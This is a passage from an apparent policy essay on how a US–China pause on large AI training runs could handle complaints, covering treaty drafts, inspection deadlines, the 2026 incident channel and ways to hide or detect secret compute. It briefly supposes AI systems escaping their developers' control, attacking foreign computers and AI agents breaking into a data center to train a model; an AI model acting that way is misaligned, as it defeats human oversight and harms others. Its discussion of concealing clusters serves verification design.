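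The procedure probably fell into disuse because the United States had easier options. Most of its earlier tariffs on Chinese goods were still in effect, so it had already imposed much of the penalty, and the agreement didn't make the complaint procedure the only way to respond. An AI agreement would need a clause making its procedure the only way to respond to a suspected breach, at least when the response is to resume training. The comparison is limited because anyone could see the missing purchases in trade statistics, and a country can make up a shortfall later. A government worried about a secret training run would be under much more pressure to act quickly.

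### Three rules for an AI pause

An AI agreement could require the complaining side to keep observing the full pause, let it prepare for training but not start, or let it take limited steps that match the suspected breach.

| Rule | What it protects | Abuse by stalling | Abuse by false complaints | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full standstill | The pause, if the suspicion is wrong | The accused finishes its run while the case continues | Small, unless the accused must shut down its cluster | Yes, for the complaining side; a secret run cannot be |
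| Preparation but no training | The complaining side's ability to catch up | The accused gains less time | A side complains in order to stay ready to train | Equipment can be dismantled; knowledge stays |
| Limited matching steps | The balance between the two sides | The accused gains little | A side invents a breach to earn a training run | Yes for withheld chips or data; no for a trained model |

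A full standstill is safest when the suspicion is false, because nobody trains anything, but if the suspicion is true, only the honest side stands still. A fair rule would have to restrain the accused side too, by requiring it to preserve its records and perhaps stop work at the suspected cluster. If an innocent company's 100,000 chips each earned $2 an hour, a 35-day shutdown would cost it $168 million. To discourage false complaints, the agreement could require whoever requests a shutdown to pay a deposit, which would go toward compensating the company if the forum cleared it. A cheaper rule would let the cluster keep serving customers while inspectors metered its power and checked the jobs it ran.

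Technology might one day enforce the standstill. Finke mentions proposals for signatories to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would immediately stop cheating at declared clusters but not at hidden ones. It would also let a government shut down its rival's data centers over a made-up complaint.

### Getting ready without starting

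A halted program takes time to restart, so it matters whether the complaining side may prepare while a case is open. Suppose it needs 60 days to assemble data, test its code and free enough chips, then 29 days to train. If it must wait for a 35-day case to end before preparing, it will have a model 124 days after the complaint. If it may prepare from the first day, it will have one after 89. In general, preparing during the case saves the length of the case or the time needed to prepare, whichever is shorter. A rival that began the same 29-day training run on the day of the complaint would still finish first, but by 60 days instead of 95.

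The United States did something similar during the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. In December 2017 it announced research and development on a ground-launched missile, which the INF Treaty allowed as long as it did not test or produce one. It offered to stop if Russia returned to compliance. The threat to catch up did not change Russia's conduct, and the United States flew a test missile 16 days after the treaty ended in August 2019.

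International law also distinguishes preparation from breach. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia acted unlawfully when it diverted the river, but not when it built the canal for the diversion. An AI agreement would need to draw the line just as clearly. For example, it could count collecting data and reserving chips as preparation, and any update to the weights of a model above a small test size as training.

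This rule has two serious weaknesses. First, a government could file a new complaint whenever the last one ended and so keep its developers permanently ready to train. The agreement could limit each side to one period of preparation a year and require it to return the chips to ordinary work, under inspection, if the forum dismissed the complaint, but engineers would keep any better training methods they had found. Second, if the pause restricted research as well as large runs, much of this preparation would itself be forbidden.

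### Matching the suspected breach

Matching steps work best when a government can reverse them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, alleging American violations. The United States responded by withholding data about its nuclear forces and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, which it described as reversible countermeasures. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits on deployed warheads. Russia never resumed its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026, so the American steps failed to restore compliance. But they gave Washington a way to respond without abandoning the limits. Under an AI pause, a complaining side could similarly hold back chip deliveries or stop sharing information about its clusters, though withholding that information would make its rival more suspicious too.

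A matching run is far more dangerous. Suppose governments make ten complaints, six of them true, and every cheat finishes one model. Under a full standstill, there are six forbidden models. If each complaint entitles the complaining side to a run, there are sixteen, because all ten complainants train a model, including the four whose complaints were false. If the four innocent governments then insist on matching those runs, there are twenty. The prospect of a matching run would deter some cheating, but it would have to prevent most of it to offset the extra models.

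If the complaining side trained a model to match the suspected breach, inspectors could seal that model until the commission decided the case. But if the complaint proved false, deleting the model would not erase what the engineers had learned by building it.

### When the waiting should end

For a pause on large training runs, the best compromise is probably to let the accuser take reversible countermeasures and prepare for training from the first day, but not train while the accused side cooperates. The Phase One deal's urgent procedure and the International Law Commission's articles are precedents for making the accuser's wait depend on cooperation. Under the articles, the bar on countermeasures lapses if the accused state fails to take part in the proceedings in good faith. An AI agreement could give the accused side three days to hand over its job records and admit inspectors. If it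 refused, its accuser could begin training at the end of the third day.

The decision is harder when the accused side has given inspectors full access and the experts still cannot agree. Letting the complaining side train at that point would reward it for making a complicated accusation. If inspectors are still metering the suspected cluster, another secret run there would be difficult and the complaining side loses relatively little by waiting longer, so it should probably have to keep pausing. If nobody has found the suspected cluster, inspectors cannot meter it, and the complaining side would need a fixed date after which it could resume training.

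## Forums already proposed or open for AI

No existing forum would let the United States and China accuse each other of secret AI training. But a research group has published a draft agreement with a detailed complaint procedure, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed, does not propose a body to hear complaints.

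### What the draft agreement settles in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at every mental task. Its draft treaty has two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that November. They call their numbers best guesses, and *A Tentative Draft* describes its drafters as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

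Both versions ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This is a hundredth of the limit in the hypothetical pause used so far, and a cluster of 100,000 chips could exceed it in about seven hours. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a facility that its government has declared. Each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected.

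These rules would settle some arguments before they reached a forum. Keeping a hundred thousand chips in an undeclared building would breach the agreement, whatever the chips were used for. Each government must prevent forbidden runs by anyone in its jurisdiction, and must report and halt any it discovers. The agreement also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accused government could not defend itself by claiming harmless intentions.

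The definition of a training run is less helpful because it leaves unclear whether successive runs on the same model count as one. Updates to a finished model have their own limit of 10^23 FLOP. A company could make twelve updates of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, for a total of more than 10^24, and argue that it had never broken a rule. At a declared site, inspectors could stop this by refusing to approve the next update, but that would not settle what the text means.

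### A complaint from start to finish

Suppose American satellites detect a large cluster in China that is missing from the chip register the draft requires China to update every 90 days. Under Article XI, the United States notifies China and sends copies to the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and to the head of the technical staff. The United States can describe the cluster as an "ambiguous situation" without alleging a breach, much as the ABM Treaty allowed. China must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify within five days. The drafters halved the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer, and If Anyone Builds It adds that even five may be too many.

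If the answer is unsatisfactory, the United States can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council can share relevant information and have the technical staff gather documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution. The United States can also request a challenge inspection under Article X. If the Council agrees, China must let inspectors in within 24 hours, whereas the chemical treaty allows 108 hours after landing for undeclared sites. Meanwhile, officials from another party may inspect vehicles and people leaving the site, though chemical inspectors may not inspect people.

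The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

The stated deadlines for clarification and access add up to six days. But neither Article X nor Article XI limits how long the Council can take to decide on an inspection or a violation, or how long inspectors can take to report. The book version provides for a vote if members cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, but that sentence is in a passage about changing technical rules, so it may not cover complaints.

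The accused side can also obstruct an inspection that the Council has approved, because both it and the accuser must approve the inspectors. The technical staff are supposed to keep lists of acceptable people, but the draft has no rule for what happens if the accused side rejects everyone on them. Final drafters could fix this by letting each government strike names only once a year, and not while a complaint is open.

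### Fifteen members or two

The two versions have almost identical complaint procedures but very different councils.

| | Version published with the book | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China at first; others may join |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
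| Finding a violation | Majority | Consensus |
| Approving runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | An international agency; 30 days of silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
| Deciding that a Protective Action was unjustified | Majority | Consensus |

The book version would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Its notes cite the chemical weapons organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and explain that the treaty has to create a new body because none exists for AI. The Council would have the same makeup as the UN Security Council, but without vetoes. The Council's main attraction is that an accused government could not block an inspection alone.

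The accuser would still need broad support. If Anyone Builds It requires approval by "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight of the 15 members. If Britain and France always voted with the United States, and Russia with China, a complaint against China would start with three votes and need five of the ten elected members. A complaint against the United States would start with two and need six, and China would surely notice this disadvantage.

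An abstention would hurt the accuser as much as a vote against, and many small countries would probably abstain to avoid taking sides. The drafters should also settle whether absent members count. Another article requires "a majority" to approve an inspection, without defining it. Ten members make a quorum, so someone could argue that six votes are enough at a poorly attended meeting.

In the November paper, the Council starts with only the United States and China as members, and both must consent to an inspection. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power over AI lies, and that the agreement can respond faster if fewer countries have to approve changes. They also want each of the two countries to get the assurance it needs while giving up as little autonomy as possible. They leave negotiators to decide who else joins the Council.

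On its face, this lets the accused side veto an inspection of its own cluster. It could probably veto a finding too, because all "proactive" decisions of the Council need consensus, and the draft does not bar a party to the dispute from taking part. The paper does not define "proactive", so an accuser might argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive and so does not need consensus. That seems a stretch, and the accused side would be unlikely to accept it. The Council could deadlock on a complaint between its two members as easily as the Korean armistice commission did.

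The Council could also let selected other countries join its debates and see sensitive information. These countries could urge an accused government to admit inspectors, but they would have no vote. The Council would choose them by consensus, so the accused government could keep them out.

Consensus makes more sense when the accused is a third country. Washington and Beijing might both want to inspect a secret cluster in a smaller state, and the agreement is meant to cover nearly every country eventually. In disputes between the two powers, requiring consensus would also prevent either from dismissing the head of the technical staff on its own during a case. But that official would still not be independent, because each power could veto the staff's decisions.

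Even between the two powers, vetoes might be rarer than one would expect from the text. A government that blocked an inspection would expect its rival to block the next one, so two governments with nothing to hide might usually consent. A guilty government would still refuse, and this would not be a breach, because the duty to provide access begins only when the Council calls for an inspection.

The paper limits inspections to 20 visits a year, but this limit has little effect between the two powers because each can refuse all 20. A simple fix would be to let each power inspect the other without the Council's approval, up to that limit.

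### What each power could check for itself

Scher and colleagues do not expect the Council to give the United States and China all the assurance they need. Under their draft, each country would also verify compliance independently, using its own intelligence agencies and the work of the agreement's technical staff. Both would promise not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately conceal anything from them, as the ABM Treaty required of its parties.

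This largely fixes the problem with the veto at declared sites. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve in writing before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could begin, so either country could block the other's runs of that size. A government could use its refusals to hold back a rival's harmless projects, but the arrangement would at least make secret training in a declared building difficult.

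The same need for consent has the opposite effect at a hidden site, where a government can refuse inspectors and keep its chips running. The draft is therefore stricter about disclosed chips than about hidden ones. Satellites and informants might persuade American officials that a building in China held 100,000 undeclared chips, but the officials would have no right to enter it without China's consent.

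National verification also cannot produce a finding that both sides accept, so a government wrongly suspected of a breach would still have only its own word to clear itself.

The rules on sharing information could make it harder to use an informant. Under Article X, the technical staff must pass everything they receive that is relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If the United States gave the staff a page from a Chinese company's training log, they would have to send it to Beijing. The same article also requires the staff to protect state secrets and whistleblowers' identities, and Scher and colleagues recognize that intelligence agencies will share little unless they trust the staff to do so. The draft does not specify which rule takes priority. Until someone settled that, an American agency would probably withhold its best evidence.

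The simplest solution would be to require the staff to share inspection results and declarations in full, but to let a government that supplies a tip control who else sees it. Intelligence agencies already follow a similar rule when they share information with allies. The accused side would have to trust that a tip it could not see was genuine. This is another reason to make inspections automatic rather than have the Council debate the evidence for each one.

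### Force without a finding

Article XII lets a government take Protective Actions when it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement's limits. The article covers countries whether or not they have signed. These actions include sabotage through hacking, seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware.

Force is supposed to be a last resort, so a government should normally first try steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and end once the threat is gone. The government has to publish a statement that identifies its targets and explains what would make it stop, though it may delay this for security reasons. It may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime.

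These limits are weaker than they look. The duty to try other steps first does not apply in emergencies or "time-sensitive situations", and almost any suspected training run would be time-sensitive. The government that acts also decides whether its evidence is credible. The Council can recommend a Protective Action, but a government can act without a recommendation or even a finding.

The Council reviews each action afterward. If a majority of the 15-member Council found an attack unjustified, it could order remedies against the attacker. In the two-member Council, the consensus rule would let the attacker block that finding. The rule would therefore protect the accused side before an attack and the accuser after it, and the accuser would know this when deciding whether to wait.

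All parties promise not to retaliate against a "measured" Protective Action. This has the same weakness as the ban on retaliation in the US–China trade deal, because the country under attack will decide for itself whether the attack was measured. The draft also invokes the right of self-defense, which the UN Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs", but many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger is so large and fast that a government may have to act before it arrives.

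They cite three precedents: the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American bombing of Iran in June 2025, and a 1998 bombing campaign against Iraq. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, so an attack by either on the other's data centers could start a much larger war. Each might reasonably doubt that the other would carry out such an attack. The threat seems more useful against smaller states than between China and the United States, whose pause matters most.

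The draft also lacks the main penalty of a reciprocal pause, because it does not entitle the complaining side to resume training. A government that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before it goes, and it can still face Protective Actions afterward. These rules avoid the danger that one side will respond to a forbidden model by training its own. But if sanctions fail against a cheating superpower, the compliant one must either attack it or tolerate the breach, unless it relies on the ordinary law of treaties to suspend the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

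Scher and colleagues hope that a timetable of hours and days is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions. They concede that no agreement can stop a government from doing whatever it thinks its security requires. But their draft does little to prevent this, since Article XI does not require the complaining side to wait for the Council. The drafters could at least require a government to request an inspection first, and let it act before a ruling only if the accused side refused.

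They propose building up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The two governments' recent agreements are closer to that early stage, although neither government has endorsed the draft.

### The September agreement on an incident channel

President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Chinese and American economic officials had already met in New York to discuss early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The visit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Instead, the two governments issued separate statements announcing what they had agreed.

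*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and the Chinese text. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, yet *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, also used "artificial intelligence". The difference may be only branding, but in an agreement that limited "super intelligence", one government could claim that the term covered just the most powerful systems and the other that it covered all AI.

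The White House did not define "incident". Before the summit, according to Stan, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. Such alerts could cover an AI system that escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign computers. But a complaint under a pause would usually concern a large training run that had harmed nobody, and the alerts would not obviously cover that.

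The two governments also disagree about where such talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Three days after the visit, China's foreign ministry said it was ready to keep talking with Washington but stressed the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, Xinhua reported. Both governments might accept a commission with one delegation from each side. Adding a neutral member would be harder, because Washington might see this as the beginning of global governance and Beijing would probably want the UN to help choose the member.

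China's foreign ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The memorandum could help if someone mistook a rogue AI system's cyberattack for a military one. It would be less suitable for complaints about training, because most of those would involve private companies.

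### What the November meeting added

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the coming summit in Shenzhen to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command of the technology. He expected the talks to help prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). According to the same report, Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The plans for the talks did not include a commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

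Two days before the leaders met, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent described the next day, came from this meeting. AsiaOne reported that the agreement included other safeguards but did not list them, and its account of the interview mentions neither the incident channel nor the dialogue.

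A government could break that pledge, but a rival would struggle to prove it. Satellites can show that a missile was launched, but not whether an officer chose the target or merely approved a machine's choice in two seconds. The public accounts do not identify anyone whom either government could formally ask if it suspected the other of a breach.

The summit also showed how closely AI talks are tied to other disputes. On the Monday before it, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. In the same television interview, he alleged that dangerous Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and said the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

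### From warnings to complaints

Bessent described the incident channel as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, EconoTimes reported. A complaint, by contrast, comes from a government that suspects the other of hiding a problem. An honest government has good reason to warn its rival that an AI system has escaped, because silence could make the escape look like an attack, but a government that is secretly training a model has no reason to report it.

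A warning channel could still prevent some false alarms during a pause. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese data center and used its chips to train a model. If Washington reported the break-in first, Beijing would have less reason to suspect the American government of ordering it, and Washington would have less reason to suspect the Chinese operator of cheating.

The two governments would have to agree on a rule before the channel could hear a complaint that one of them had broken it. They have promised to talk about AI's risks but have not publicly promised to limit training. If China started the largest training run in history tomorrow, the United States could object that it was dangerous but would have no agreed limit to cite.

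The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after their warships had been harassing each other, sometimes to the point of collision. The agreement set modest rules for how captains should behave near the other side's ships, such as a ban on simulated attacks. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review them. Naval officers could discuss a near miss without resolving the wider conflict between their countries because they had a common text and knew how ships handled.

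An AI version could begin with rules far short of a pause. For example, each government might promise to declare clusters above a certain size, or to notify the other before an unusually large training run. Officials would get practice with evidence and deadlines by handling questions about missing declarations while the stakes were fairly low. The planned exchange of testing methods would also introduce to each other the technical specialists who would later have to examine logs together.

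Besides agreeing on a rule, the governments would need to give each side the right to ask about the other's conduct and require an answer by a fixed date. The institute's 36 hours and five days would be a reasonable place to start. The governments would also need to name the people who would handle these questions. So far, economic officials have led much of the work. They are senior enough to get answers, but they also negotiate tariffs and chip sales, so a question about a suspicious cluster could easily become part of a trade bargain. A separate office with its own technical staff would be safer.

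Complaints and warnings should probably go through separate channels. A government that reported an escaped model might give its rival evidence that it had trained one above the limit, and it would hesitate to report if the rival could immediately use the report to bring a case against it. The agreement could protect prompt and honest reports by letting them justify questions and inspection, but not a return to training. It would have to deny that protection to a government that had ordered the prohibited training run, because otherwise a government could cheat, finish its model, and then confess and still be protected.

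A commitment to keep talking during a dispute may be the hardest thing to add. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea. China canceled them in August 2022 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI agreement could provide that complaints continue even when other talks stop, and that a government that misses a meeting loses the right to delay the case. Either government could ignore such a clause, but doing so would break the agreement rather than just turn down a meeting.

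A joint commission would take time to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union took a year after signing the ABM Treaty to adopt their commission's regulations, and the United States and China have not yet announced that they want a commission.

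## Whether a ruling could come in time

A joint commission can stop a secret training run only if it rules before the run ends. Suppose the pause bars any run above 10^26 FLOP, and shipping records suggest that a large consignment of AI chips has gone to an aluminum smelter in western China. China has declared no cluster there and says the smelter bought some servers to control its furnaces. American analysts can't tell whether the consignment held 20,000 chips or 100,000. A smelter would be a good place to hide a cluster because it already draws an enormous amount of power day and night.

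### How long the run would take

A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. An H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s and 146 days on 20,000. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, takes about three days on 10,000 H100s.

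The table shows how much of each training run the operator would have finished by the deadlines in earlier procedures if the other side had complained on the day training began.

| Procedure | Days | 10^26 FLOP, 100,000 chips | 10^26 FLOP, 20,000 chips | 10^24 FLOP, 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement: answer and access | 6 | 21% | 4% | Finished |
| Chemical challenge inspection of an undeclared site | 11.5 | 39% | 8% | Finished |
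| The same, after first seeking an explanation | 23.5 | 80% | 16% | Finished |
| Iran deal: access to a suspected site | 24 | 82% | 16% | Finished |
| Iran deal: complaint, up to referral to the UN | 35 | Finished | 24% | Finished |
| Iran deal: complaint, up to the return of sanctions | 65 | Finished | 44% | Finished |
| US–China trade deal: consultations | 75 | Finished | 51% | Finished |
| US–Soviet commission: wait for the next regular session | up to about 180 | Finished | Finished | Finished |

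Most of these totals are optimistic. The draft agreement sets no time limit for its Council to approve an inspection, the chemical weapons figures leave out travel time, and the parties to the Iran deal extended a 65-day process to more than five years.

The runs could also be faster. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes a less precise number format that doubles an H100's speed. That would cut the 29-day run to about 15 days, and only the first two procedures in the table would finish before the run did.

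A lower limit on training leaves even less time. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could train it in 28 hours, and no hearing could finish in that time. With a limit that low, the two powers would have to rely on keeping chips out of undeclared buildings, and the commission would mostly hear disputes about where chips were.

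### The time before anyone complains

The table assumes that the United States complains on the first day, which is very unlikely. If the only remedy were an 11.5-day inspection, the United States would have to complain by day 17 of the run on 100,000 chips, or by day 134 of the run on 20,000. Past complaints took much longer. The United States took almost two years after the first test of the Soviet SS-19 missile to complain about its size, and roughly five years to complain about the Russian 9M729.

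Large clusters are at least easier to find. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). If a state still had to build its data center, its rival would have at least four more months, the record for construction, and perhaps 12, Finke's figure for the fastest planned gigawatt site. A rival that spotted the foundations would have time before training began to go through every procedure in the table except the last.

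There would be no such warning at the smelter, because the building and its power supply already exist. Parshall estimates that about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, each use so much electricity that a cluster of 20,000 chips would account for at most a fifth of it. China, which makes more than half the world's aluminum, probably has more such sites.

Tracking the chips is more promising than searching buildings, but it has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies can surely do better, but they might still miss 20,000 chips, which are only 0.1 percent of the total.

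A cheat could also use fewer chips and take longer, up to a point. In normal times a very long run isn't worth starting, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. In a formula that Parshall takes from earlier work, the longest run worth starting lasts

T = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware value + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

where each growth rate is per year and on a logarithmic scale. At today's rates T is about 4.5 months, or 137 days, so the 146-day run at the smelter would be slightly too long to be worth starting. Under a pause that also slowed research and investment, T would rise to about two years. A pause therefore makes slow secret runs worthwhile. They give a commission much more time, but they need fewer chips, which are harder to find.

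At the extreme, a cheat could split the training run across many small sites. Each site would train its own copy of the model and periodically share what it had learned with the others. Parshall calculates that 131 sites with 16 chips each could finish 10^26 FLOP within two years, and that about 235,000 American sites could hide a cluster of that size. If inspectors visited about 2,650 of those sites a year at random and never overlooked a cluster at a site they visited, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within the two years. On average, they would make the first discovery after about eight months, early enough for any procedure in the table. But shutting down that one site would remove less than 1 percent of the computing power, and the other 130 could continue the run.

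This search also needs electricity records that the searcher trusts, so it suits a government that is policing its own companies. British Columbia's electric utility ran a similar search for stolen power, comparing readings along its power lines with customers' meters, and cut theft by more than 80 percent. Much of the stolen power went to cannabis growers, whose sites each drew about as much as 16 chips. American inspectors in China would depend on Chinese meters, and the draft agreement would allow them at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

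### What a month of waiting costs

If the smelter does contain a secret project, its engineers use the time the hearing takes to train a model and find ways to train the next one with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The researchers put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 tests. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, to work out how much extra computing raises capability, and attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods.

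At that rate, a government whose research paused for 35 days while its rival's continued would need 6^(35/365), or about 1.19 times, as much computing as the rival to get the same result. After 65 days the factor would be about 1.38. The United States could easily make up for either delay, since it has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, according to Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. China would find this much harder if it were the one waiting.

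These factors are rough. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending on which Llama family they used. At fiftyfold, 65 days would double the computing a government needed to catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older estimate of two- to sixfold a year. At twofold, 35 days would increase the computing needed by only about 7 percent.

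A secret team with few chips might also learn more slowly than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods help much less at small scales. Over a decade, they may have reduced the computation needed for runs of about 10^16 FLOP by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field. Most of the measured gain at larger scales came from one change, replacing an older network design with the transformer, which today's language models use. Because progress is so uneven, the waiting side would lose little during most hearings but could lose a great deal during one that coincided with a breakthrough, so the average monthly gain is a poor guide to the risk.

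The waiting side's position at the start matters too. Freedom Frequency puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Finke puts it at about seven. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that China could fall as much as nine months behind. A researcher quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) called the American lead "narrow and fragile". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but that figure can't be converted directly into months.

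With a lead of seven months, the United States would lose at most about a sixth of that lead by waiting 35 days, or almost a third by waiting 65. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a secret project would move more slowly than an open industry. China is already behind, and if it suspected the United States of cheating and waited 65 days, it could end up nine months behind instead of seven. China might therefore insist on shorter deadlines than the United States would, or on the right to prepare for training while a case was open.

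### If AI does the research

All of these margins shrink if AI systems take over AI research. If the compute needed for a given training run falls sixfold a year, a run that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and 100,000 chips could finish it in five days. If automated research made three years of such progress in one, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 1.7 during a 35-day hearing and about 2.6 during a 65-day hearing. A seven-month lead would shrink to about ten weeks of work. Construction could not go three times faster, but a cheat would need a much smaller building.

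It is uncertain whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this question. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over more kinds of research task and do each task with less computing, both fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the historical data are too noisy. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, so past averages may already understate the pace.

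In Tadepalli's model, the computing that matters is used to run AI systems that do research, not to train them. A pause that permitted inference would leave that computing available. A government could spend months having its existing models look for better training methods in declared buildings, then do a much shorter forbidden training run. The commission would have very little time to deal with the run unless the pause also covered the research.

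In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a limit of that kind for companies. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checked them. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 percent of computing from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. The logs would also save time in a dispute, because a hearing could begin with records the auditor had already verified.

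### When waiting is better than resuming

Suppose the United States must choose between resuming training now and waiting d days for the commission to rule on the smelter. Let p be the probability that the breach is real. If it is, each day of waiting costs the United States r. If it isn't, resuming wrongly destroys a pause worth C. Finally, let a be the chance that the hearing clears China if China is innocent. If the hearing doesn't clear China, the United States resumes anyway, so waiting helps only when China is both innocent and able to show it. Waiting is the better choice when

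p · r · d < (1 − p) · a · C

The left side is the expected loss from delay, and the right side is the expected value of avoiding a mistake. Suppose C is 100 and r is 2. If the United States thinks a breach is 30 percent likely and the hearing would clear an innocent China 60 percent of the time, it should be willing to wait up to 70 days. If it thinks a breach is 70 percent likely, the limit falls to about 13 days. If the hearing would also clear an innocent China only 20 percent of the time (a = 0.2), the limit is about four days, which is less than the draft agreement allows for an answer.

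The length of the wait depends only on the ratio of C to r, so faster AI progress does not necessarily shorten it. Faster progress makes each day of falling behind more damaging, but if it also makes AI more dangerous, it raises the value of keeping the pause.

The values of a matter as much as the deadlines, and the accused side can do the most to raise them. The draft agreement's register includes chips' serial numbers where available. If the shipping records also listed them, China could clear the smelter within days by showing inspectors the same chips running in a declared data center. Without such a register, China would have to prove that a huge industrial plant contained no hidden room, and a commission might never be sure.

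### How evidence changes the wait

Dividing the rule by p and r gives the longest wait that is worthwhile:

d = (a · C ÷ r) × (1 − p) ÷ p

The last factor is the odds that the accused side is innocent, so evidence of a breach with a likelihood ratio of k divides the wait by k.

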